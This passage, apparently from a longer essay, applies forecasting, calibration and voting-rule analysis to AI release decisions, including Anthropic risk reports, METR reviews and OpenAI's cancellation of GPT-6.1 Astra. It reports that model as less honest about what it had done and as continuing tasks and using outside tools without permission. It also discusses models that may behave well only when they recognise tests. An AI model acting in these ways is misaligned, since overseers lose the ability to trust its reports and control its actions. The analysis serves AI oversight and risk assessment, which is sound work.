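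Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, shows that the same correction could make other people's estimates much less accurate. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than 40 countries, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Multiplying the officials' log-odds by 2.2 would have turned 90% into 99% and 10% into 0.8%.

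The officials' Brier scores averaged 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. Friedman randomly chose some of them to read a roughly two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Those who read it did better, averaging 0.274 against 0.291 for the others, but still worse than if they had answered 50% throughout.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions quickly and by intuition. The Canadian analysts wrote reports on subjects they knew, and their forecasts were reviewed by managers, and often by other experts, before they went out. The analysts also chose which forecasts to make, while the officials had to answer the questions in the survey.

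An AI company could get either result. A quick poll of staff before a release may resemble Friedman's survey, and a risk report that several managers have edited may resemble the Canadian forecasts. The company can't tell which way to adjust its judges' forecasts until it has compared some of them with outcomes.

### Blame for the last mistake

Critics attacked American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and soon afterwards for reading too much into the evidence when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". After a miss, an agency lowers its threshold for issuing warnings. The extra false alarms give it a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises the threshold and becomes more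 likely to miss the next threat.

Tetlock and Mellers describe the problem using signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart and where they choose to draw the line. Suppose analysts score each case for danger, and the scores for safe and dangerous cases form two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The agency can move the line without getting any better at telling safe cases from dangerous ones.

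| Where the agency draws the line | Dangerous cases it warns about | Safe cases it warns about |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre of the safe cases (after a miss) | 98% | 50% |
| Halfway between the two centres | 84% | 16% |
| At the centre of the dangerous cases (after a false alarm) | 50% | 2% |

Critics who look only at the latest failure will push the agency back and forth between the rows of this table. Better analysis could reduce both kinds of error at once, but Tetlock and Mellers point out that nobody knows how much the agencies could improve, because they have rarely measured their own accuracy.

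The blame also gives agencies a reason not to score their forecasts' accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers describe estimates so full of words like "could" and "might" that almost any outcome would fit them. Readers may take "could" to mean 20% or 80%. Such language protects the analyst, but it hides the probability and any caution the analyst added to it.

Tetlock and Mellers want analysts to give numerical probabilities and be graded with proper scoring rules, and they want elected leaders to decide how to weigh misses against false alarms. They admit that leaders may refuse, because few politicians would want to be caught accepting any chance of missing a radiological attack on an American city. Taken literally, refusing to risk any miss would mean accepting any number of false alarms, which no agency could put into practice.

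A serious difficulty with keeping caution in the threshold is that a chief executive may not want to set one. An executive who signs a 2% threshold has agreed in writing to release models with a 1.9% chance of causing serious harm, and a court or a newspaper could quote the threshold after a disaster. Without a threshold, forecasters have to guess what level of risk would be acceptable, and some will adjust their forecasts to fit that guess.

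Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies show their overseers a choice of scores, each weighting misses and false alarms differently. Leaders who couldn't tolerate even a 1% chance of a miss could argue for that in public instead of pressing analysts for higher estimates. An AI company's board could similarly choose among a few thresholds, each listed with the number of misses and false alarms expected, which would at least make it harder to pretend that any of them has no downside.

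People can be held responsible for outcomes without becoming defensive. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. They found that a focus on outcomes had long-term benefits, although earlier researchers had warned that it tends to harm judgment. One likely reason is that tournament organizers judge people on many questions, by a rule they know in advance, rather than on one disaster.

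### Fifty-fifty on bin Laden

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) recounts a March 2011 meeting at which advisers told President Obama how likely they thought it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%, and the agency's deputy director of intelligence, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Most people seemed to put it at about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about fifty-fifty.

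Friedman and Zeckhauser thought this was too low. If the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seemed equally credible, the president should have averaged them to get 69%. They assume the advisers had all seen the same evidence, so no separate information justified extremizing the average. They thought the 40% estimate deserved less weight because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the others. Leaving it out would raise the average to 78%. But the team leader who gave 95% may have become too attached to the theory.

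Morell's forecast was lower partly because a false alarm nine years earlier, on the unrelated question of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had made him cautious. He had taken part in that debate. Friedman and Zeckhauser allow that the experience may have usefully corrected overconfidence, or may have been irrelevant and influenced him too much.

Friedman and Zeckhauser object that people who tilt a probability towards caution are mixing up how likely something is with how good or bad it would be. An analyst who fears sending soldiers to the wrong house will understate the chance that bin Laden is there, but the same analyst will overstate the chance of a terrorist attack. A reader who doesn't know which mistake the analyst feared can't undo the adjustment.

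In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay disputes that Obama was estimating a probability at all. Kay says the president had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound. Obama may therefore have said "fifty-fifty" to mean that he didn't know, like the survey respondents Fischhoff and De Bruin studied.

Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. Obama was evidently willing to act at 50%, so the choice between 50% and 69% did not affect his decision, but it would have mattered to a president who needed at least 60%.

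Friedman and Zeckhauser also suggest that analysts express doubt by giving one probability and saying how far new information might move it, which they consider better than shading the number or giving a range. Suppose a panel puts a model's risk at 1.5% and the threshold is 2%, with C = 1 and L = 50. Two more weeks of testing have a 10% chance of raising the estimate to 10%, and otherwise will lower it to about 0.56%. Releasing now has an expected cost of 0.75, while testing first and then deciding has an expected cost of 0.35, plus the cost of the delay. The company should wait if the delay costs less than 0.4, even though the panel's estimate is still 1.5%.

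### Counting the same caution twice

People may raise a probability estimate because the outcome is severe, without meaning to mislead anyone. The psychologist Elke Weber argued in 1994 that people shift their judgments when an error in one direction would be worse than an error in the other. In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009), Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn tested this with displays that showed the probability unambiguously. Participants judged a controllable event more likely when its outcome was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral.

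Harris, Corner and Hahn thought the unequal consequences of wrong guesses explained this better than a general tendency for severity to distort people's sense of probability. If someone could act on the estimate to prevent the harm, guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, so people guess high. This is sensible if the estimate is the only way to be cautious. But in a release decision, the harm from a miss has already lowered the threshold, so guessing high counts the same harm twice.

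In the earlier example, a judge triples the odds of harm to be safe, and a manager who suspects this divides them by three. The table shows how each combination of their choices affects the company's 2% threshold when C = 1 and L = 50.

| Judge | Manager | Honest risk above which the company holds | Cost of a miss that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Accepts the report | 2% | 50 |
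| Triples the odds | Accepts the report | 0.68% | 148 |
| Triples the odds | Divides by three | 2% | 50 |
| Reports honestly | Divides by three | 5.8% | 17 |

In the second row, the company acts as though a miss cost about three times what its directors decided. If a team leader also triples the odds when summarising the judges' reports, the implied cost rises to about 440. The case in the last row is more dangerous, because a judge who honestly reports 5% will see the company release the model and may conclude that they must exaggerate next time to get a warning through.

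The decision in the third row is right only because the judge and the manager have guessed each other's habits correctly. Replacing either one would make those guesses unreliable, and people might not notice.

A company could measure this effect before a release by giving two groups of judges the same test results and asking both for the probability that users will get past a particular safeguard. It would tell one group that a failure would be embarrassing and the other that it could kill people. If the second group gives higher probabilities, the difference is an estimate of how much the severity of a failure raised the forecast. The same check would work for a staff survey.

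### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints, and the engineers feared that cold would make the seals too stiff to work. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and the forecast for this one was about 26°F. The shuttle launched anyway, a seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

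The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard testimony about that evening's telephone conference. George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he also said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break to talk privately, which lasted about thirty minutes. During the break, a senior manager, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

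Contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he hadn't noticed the change until days later. The engineer Roger Boisjoly recalled a colleague saying that they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. They could never have proved that. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals didn't fail even on the fatal flight.

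Asking engineers to prove that a launch is dangerous, rather than that it is safe, moves the threshold in the cost-loss model from close to zero to close to 100%. Nobody at the conference announced such a change or argued that a higher risk was now acceptable. Managers did have the cost of holding (C) in mind, since investigators asked Mason about a remark by Mulloy that they wouldn't be able to launch until April. That was a legitimate point about C, but it came up in an argument over whether the engineers' evidence was good enough.

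These accounts come from people explaining themselves after a disaster, and they differ. Mason said the remarks from NASA made little difference to his thinking. He and Lund remembered the managers' final review as a calm discussion of the facts, after which they still had to make a judgment. Boisjoly didn't dispute the managers' right to make it.

A written threshold would have made it harder to reverse the burden of proof without anyone noticing, but it might not have been enough. According to the commission, the officials who made the final decision never knew that Thiokol had first advised against launching. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects office at Marshall, testified that he decided not to pass the concern up to the next level. However low a threshold those officials had set, they would have compared it with a forecast that left out Thiokol's warning.

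A demand for numbers could also have worked against the engineers. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, because he had no data. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". A forecasting panel would have to accept a rough figure from someone in his position, or it would favour whoever had the most data. Rough figures are easier to use when the threshold is low. If the company holds any release with an estimated risk above 0.2%, a reviewer can object without deciding whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

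### How many reviewers must approve

Many organisations ask several reviewers for a yes or no instead of pooling probabilities. They can then also add caution through the voting rule. Suppose five reviewers each wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all five must approve, a dangerous model is released only when all five are wrong, with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If one approval is enough, a dangerous model is blocked only when all five are right, so it is released about 67% of the time.

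The table applies these rules to 1,000 models, 10 of them harmful, with C = 1.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Cost if L = 50 | Cost if L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 0.03% | 340 | 3,365 |
| Three (a majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 96 | 356 |
| Four | 0.67% | 26% | 273 | 304 |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 676 | 677 |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates misses but blocks two thirds of the safe models. With L = 50, it produces a larger loss than the 500 from releasing everything. Of these rules, a majority gives the smallest loss at L = 50, and four approvals give the smallest at L = 500. So a company that thinks a miss is ten times worse should require one more approval, and the reviewers needn't change how they judge the evidence.

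All of this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If they share one error because they all relied on the same faulty test, they are always right or wrong together. Every rule then releases 20% of dangerous models and blocks 20% of safe ones, and the loss at L = 50 is 306, the same as for a single reviewer.

Even a small shared error removes most of the protection that unanimity offers. Suppose each of five reviewers wrongly clears 20% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, requiring all five approvals releases 0.03% of dangerous models. If a faulty test fools all five about one dangerous model in twenty, and their other errors are independent, the same rule releases 5.0%, even though each reviewer's overall error rate is still 20%. Under majority rule, the shared error raises the figure only from 5.8% to 7.9%. A company that relies on unanimity to stop dangerous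 releases therefore needs to find out what its reviewers have in common.

A vote also discards information about how far each estimate is from the threshold. In the panel of five whose estimates ran from 0.1% to 20%, three members were below a 2% threshold and two were above it, so a majority would release the model. If the two objectors had said 2.1% and 2.2% instead of 3% and 20%, the vote would have been the same, but the average estimate would have been 1.2% instead of 4.9%. The rule may also affect how carefully people vote, since a reviewer who knows that four colleagues can each stop a release may be quicker to approve it.

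*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any of several units can accept a project by itself. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. A company with several layers of review is a hierarchy, but the AI industry as a whole is closer to a polyarchy, because each developer can release a model even if all the others have judged such a model too dangerous.

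Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. One of their examples is a group of scientists who have created a dangerous form of a virus and must each decide whether to publish their work. If everyone acts on their own honest judgment, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that one of them has made a large enough mistake to do so.

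Suppose five companies could each release models with the same dangerous ability, and each decides by majority vote of five independent reviewers. Each company would wrongly release such a model 5.8% of the time. If the companies' errors are also independent, the chance that at least one company does so is 26%. To bring that down to 5.8%, each company would have to reduce its own rate to about 1.2%.

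Shared errors make a panel that must be unanimous less safe than independent errors would, but they reduce the risk when any company can release on its own. If all five companies made the same mistakes, they would release the dangerous ability together or not at all, and the chance of release would stay at 5.8%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to the others' decisions as well as to their own estimate. A company that would otherwise release a model could treat four rivals' decisions to hold theirs back as evidence that it has missed something. It can do this only if the rivals disclose that they held a model back and why, and if they did so because of the danger rather than for commercial reasons.

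## How AI companies turned many judgments into one decision, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025 Anthropic has published risk reports on its models and has let METR, an independent testing organisation, read and criticise fuller private versions. In 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model shortly before its planned release, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models already in use. Most of the judgments behind these decisions reached the public as ticked boxes, test results or words such as "low", and few were given as probabilities.

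### Sixteen staff and Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. It reasoned that the model couldn't yet do the work of the company's entry-level AI researchers, and that AI research would give early warning of the same danger in other fields. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests, so those tests could measure little further progress. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

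The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five gave other answers, and Anthropic then messaged them. According to the model's system card, the technical document Anthropic published about it, these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or took a more pessimistic view of the model on reflection. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

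One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to report 15 answers under 50% and one missing answer, and expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Checking only the high answers biases the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 6 of the 16 really thought the chance was above 50%, but two of them ticked a low answer by mistake, and two of the other ten ticked a high answer by mistake. Six people would still have ticked a high answer. A company that follows up with only those six will find two mistakes and lower its count to four. That count is too low because the company never contacts the two people who ticked a low answer by mistake.

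METR was more concerned that staff might feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when someone from the company questioned them. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also criticised the survey's wording. Staff were told in the opening that their answers would help to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

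METR treated the small sample as a minor problem, but it could matter if only a few people had seen what the model could do. If one researcher in ten had watched Opus 4.6 do an entry-level job well, a random group of 16 would have a 19% chance of including none of them.

### Why "under 50%" cannot be set against a 2% threshold

The survey was about what the model can do, but a release decision requires a probability of harm. To connect the two, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the model can replace a researcher and 0.5% if it can't. The table shows the overall risk that each of four judges' answers would then imply.

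| Judge's probability that the model can replace a researcher | Implied risk of catastrophe | Decision at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | Release |
| 5% | 1.0% | Release |
| 20% | 2.4% | Hold |
| 45% | 4.8% | Hold |

All four would have ticked the same box, "under 50%". The decision changes when the judge's probability reaches about 16%, and the survey could not show which side of that figure anyone was on. Asking more people wouldn't help, because a hundred answers of "under 50%" would still show only that the average is under 50%.

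METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people give any percentage. In the example, a judge who ticked "<1%" would put the overall risk below about 0.6%, which the company could compare with its threshold.

A finer scale would not make the answers calibrated. METR doubted that they were, because its experiments with software developers had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects productivity. In its own survey of AI use a few weeks later, METR (2026) called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, and said the worst problem with surveys is that people have trouble with complex quantitative questions.

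METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. AI systems might run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. In the example, the 0.5% is the remaining risk if the model can't replace a researcher. If that figure were 3%, the company should hold back the model even if all 16 staff were certain it couldn't replace one.

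METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Evidence from after the release persuaded it, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. Anthropic had also privately shown METR other evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient.

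By April, when METR finished its review, the uneventful months since the February release were a good reason to think the model safe, but the company didn't have that evidence when it released the model. A quiet outcome is also weak evidence that the decision was good, since a company that releases a model with a 5% risk of catastrophe will see no catastrophe 95% of the time.

Later assessments drew on more evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) considered the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff. METR also had ten business days of access to the model, which it used to run a few tests of its own. But Anthropic supplied the 212 scores, and benchmark results tend to rise together, so the scores provide much less evidence than 212 independent results would.

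### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic also publishes sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model might contribute to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says the company judged this risk to be "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 described the risk in the same words.

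An internal Anthropic team stress-tested the argument in the Opus 4.6 report. METR (2026) read that team's draft review and got answers to more than two dozen questions of its own. METR accepted the verdict but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It worried that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment could have missed more.

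METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are stronger evidence if a problem would show quickly. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the model had a dangerous tendency, and that such a tendency would cause a visible incident in 10% of weeks. Five quiet weeks would lower the 5% to 3.0%, and twelve would lower it to 1.5%. If the tendency would show in only 1% of weeks, twelve quiet weeks would lower the 5% only to 4.5%, and if the model would misbehave only when nobody could notice, even a quiet year would leave it at 5%.

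In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can see from these labels that the estimate rose, but not by how much. A company with a 2% threshold should carry on as before if the estimate rose from 0.1% to 1%, but stop if it rose from 1% to 3%. The labels also can't be given a Brier score, which requires a numerical probability.

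Verbal probabilities cause a further problem when an argument has several parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. The report supports this with four separate claims. Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", and so does Anthropic's alignment assessment. Experiments with deliberately bad training make it "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of the training Anthropic actually used.

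Whether four weaker phrases add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much the evidence behind them overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each figure is what someone who started from 50% would conclude from that evidence alone. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the combined probability is 1.8%. If they all reflect the same evidence, averaging their log-odds gives about 27%. Some overlap is likely, since a model that recognised tests could make both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models look too reassuring.

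Anthropic also judged it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment. If that means 60%, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% will put the chance of uncontained misalignment at 0.4%, and one who takes it to mean 10% will put it at 4%. Those two readers would make opposite decisions at a 2% threshold.

Outside review of the August report was limited at first. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could have requested an outside review but hadn't. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but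 it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research so much that people could no longer keep up with the risks. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident of this than before.

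*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public wording with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

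An estimate of 1.97 is almost no evidence that the true speed-up is below 2. If there is an 80% chance that the true speed-up lies between 1.3 and 3, with 1.97 in the middle, the chance that it exceeds 2 is about 48%. Anthropic had reasons to think its estimate was too high. If the middle of the range were 1.8, the chance would fall to about 37%, and at 1.6 it would fall to about 25%.

The cost-loss model applies to warnings as well as releases. Let C be the cost of declaring that the threshold has been crossed and L the loss from failing to declare it when it has. If there is a 37% chance that the threshold has been crossed, the company should declare a crossing if L is more than about 2.7 times C. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not makes sense only if L is no more than twice C, which is an odd assumption for an early warning. A year earlier, Anthropic had activated its Level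 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without determining that the model needed them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". This criticism relies little on hindsight, because the private report already contained the figure of 1.97 and the doubts about it. The public could not make the same criticism until November.

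### METR's own estimate and Anthropic's change of position

METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR also considered speed-ups of 1.3 and 3 times plausible.

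Brinsa notes that most of the team, but not all, held this view. A decision maker can learn more from a majority view with a range than from a yes or no, but would have learned even more from each member's separate estimate. If one person estimated 1.2 and the rest estimated 2.1, that would call for different follow-up work than if the estimates were spread evenly between 1.3 and 3.

Part of the estimate came from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varied between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers'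 models, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR considered this very loose evidence. The two figures can both be roughly right, because a person's work is only part of what it takes to build a model. If AI made half of the process 12 times faster but didn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs, the whole process would go about 1.8 times faster. METR researcher Kwa (2026) had published a model of such bottlenecks in July and noted that others at METR disagreed with its assumptions and conclusion.

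METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7. METR's central figures therefore just reach a threshold that counts every cause of faster progress, but fall short of one that counts only AI's contribution. The comparison also depends on the starting period. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

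Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

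METR had possible biases in both directions. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed.

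Some conclusions from METR's staff were also stronger than others. In its official review, METR called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading the November study that it "looks like" the company had crossed it.

Later in November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Under its policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold, and the company said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic therefore never conceded that its August statement was wrong. METR's estimate for October doesn't prove it wrong either, because the pace could have risen between July and October. The clearest fault in the August report is that Anthropic gave a yes-or-no answer to a question on which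 its own evidence was almost evenly balanced. Readers could have identified this fault at the time if they had seen the private text.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the launch after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

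Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its instructions more readily, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI said it shelved the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

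Jain explained the decision by comparing the new model with the old one, but didn't say what the bar for release was, how far below it the model fell, or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company estimated a probability of serious harm or simply refused to release a model that had become less honest.

OpenAI may not have needed such an estimate. Deception and overstepping happen often enough that testers can count them. If a model oversteps in one task out of 200, a tester who runs 2,000 tasks should see about ten cases, and about twenty if a new version oversteps twice as often. The panel in the earlier examples has no similar way to tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 2% risk. Judges who disagree about catastrophe could still agree that the model was less reliable than the previous one.

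Holding the model probably also did little harm. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Its customers lost only the improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and only until a better model was ready. If the harm from holding is 0.1 instead of 1 and the harm from a miss is still 50, the decision threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%. A company that releases models every few weeks can therefore be much stricter about each one, as long as its competitors don't gain much from the delay.

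The cancellation followed a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving across the industry. OpenAI may have learned from those incidents that such behaviour is dangerous, and so improved its forecast. Or it may have become more afraid of being blamed for the next incident, which would be the first half of the ping-pong that Tetlock and Mellers described in intelligence agencies. The decision would look the same either way. Nobody will learn whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed anyone, so the decision can't be counted as a correct hold or a false alarm.

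Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove all of its risk. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model it called "Model 2", which seemed more powerful than its best released model, but that the company was not slowing its development work overall. Staff can use a model inside a company for months, and some of the most serious worries concern that use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A panel that meets just before the public launch is too late to address these risks, because the decision that matters for them is whether to let the company's own staff use the model.

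### The June withdrawal as a possible false alarm

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that this and similar interventions amount to a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

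The models' return after 19 days doesn't show whether the withdrawal was a false alarm. The risk could have been real and 19 days enough to reduce it, or it could have been negligible from the start. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what officials feared on 12 June, how likely they thought it was, and what had changed by 1 July.

Withdrawing a model can be the right decision even if the alarm proves false. Suppose the 19 days let engineers find and fix half of the dangerous flaws, and the costs are the same as in the earlier example of safeguards that prevented half the loss. Withdrawal is then worthwhile when the risk is above 0.4%, the same threshold as in that example. If officials withdrew every model with a 1% risk, they would be wrong about 99 models out of 100 but would still prevent more than twice as much loss as they caused. If nobody uses the time to look for flaws,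 however, the pause only postpones the harm.

Temporarily withdrawing a model also causes problems that delaying its launch doesn't. It disrupts customers who have already built the model into their work, and it can't undo any harm done in the first few days. Officials with concerns therefore do better to raise them before release.

When the government can block a model that a company has approved, the model in effect needs two approvals. Suppose each body decides by a majority of five independent reviewers who are wrong 20% of the time, as in the earlier example of voting rules. Requiring both approvals cuts the share of dangerous models that get through from 5.8% to 0.3%, but raises the share of safe models blocked from 5.8% to about 11%. Over 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, the second approval raises the total loss from 96 to 123 if a miss counts as 50, but lowers it from 356 to 138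 if a miss counts as 500. A government that counts harm to everyone may well put a miss closer to 500 than the company does. The second approval helps less if officials rely on the company's own test results, because the two bodies would then tend to approve the same dangerous models.
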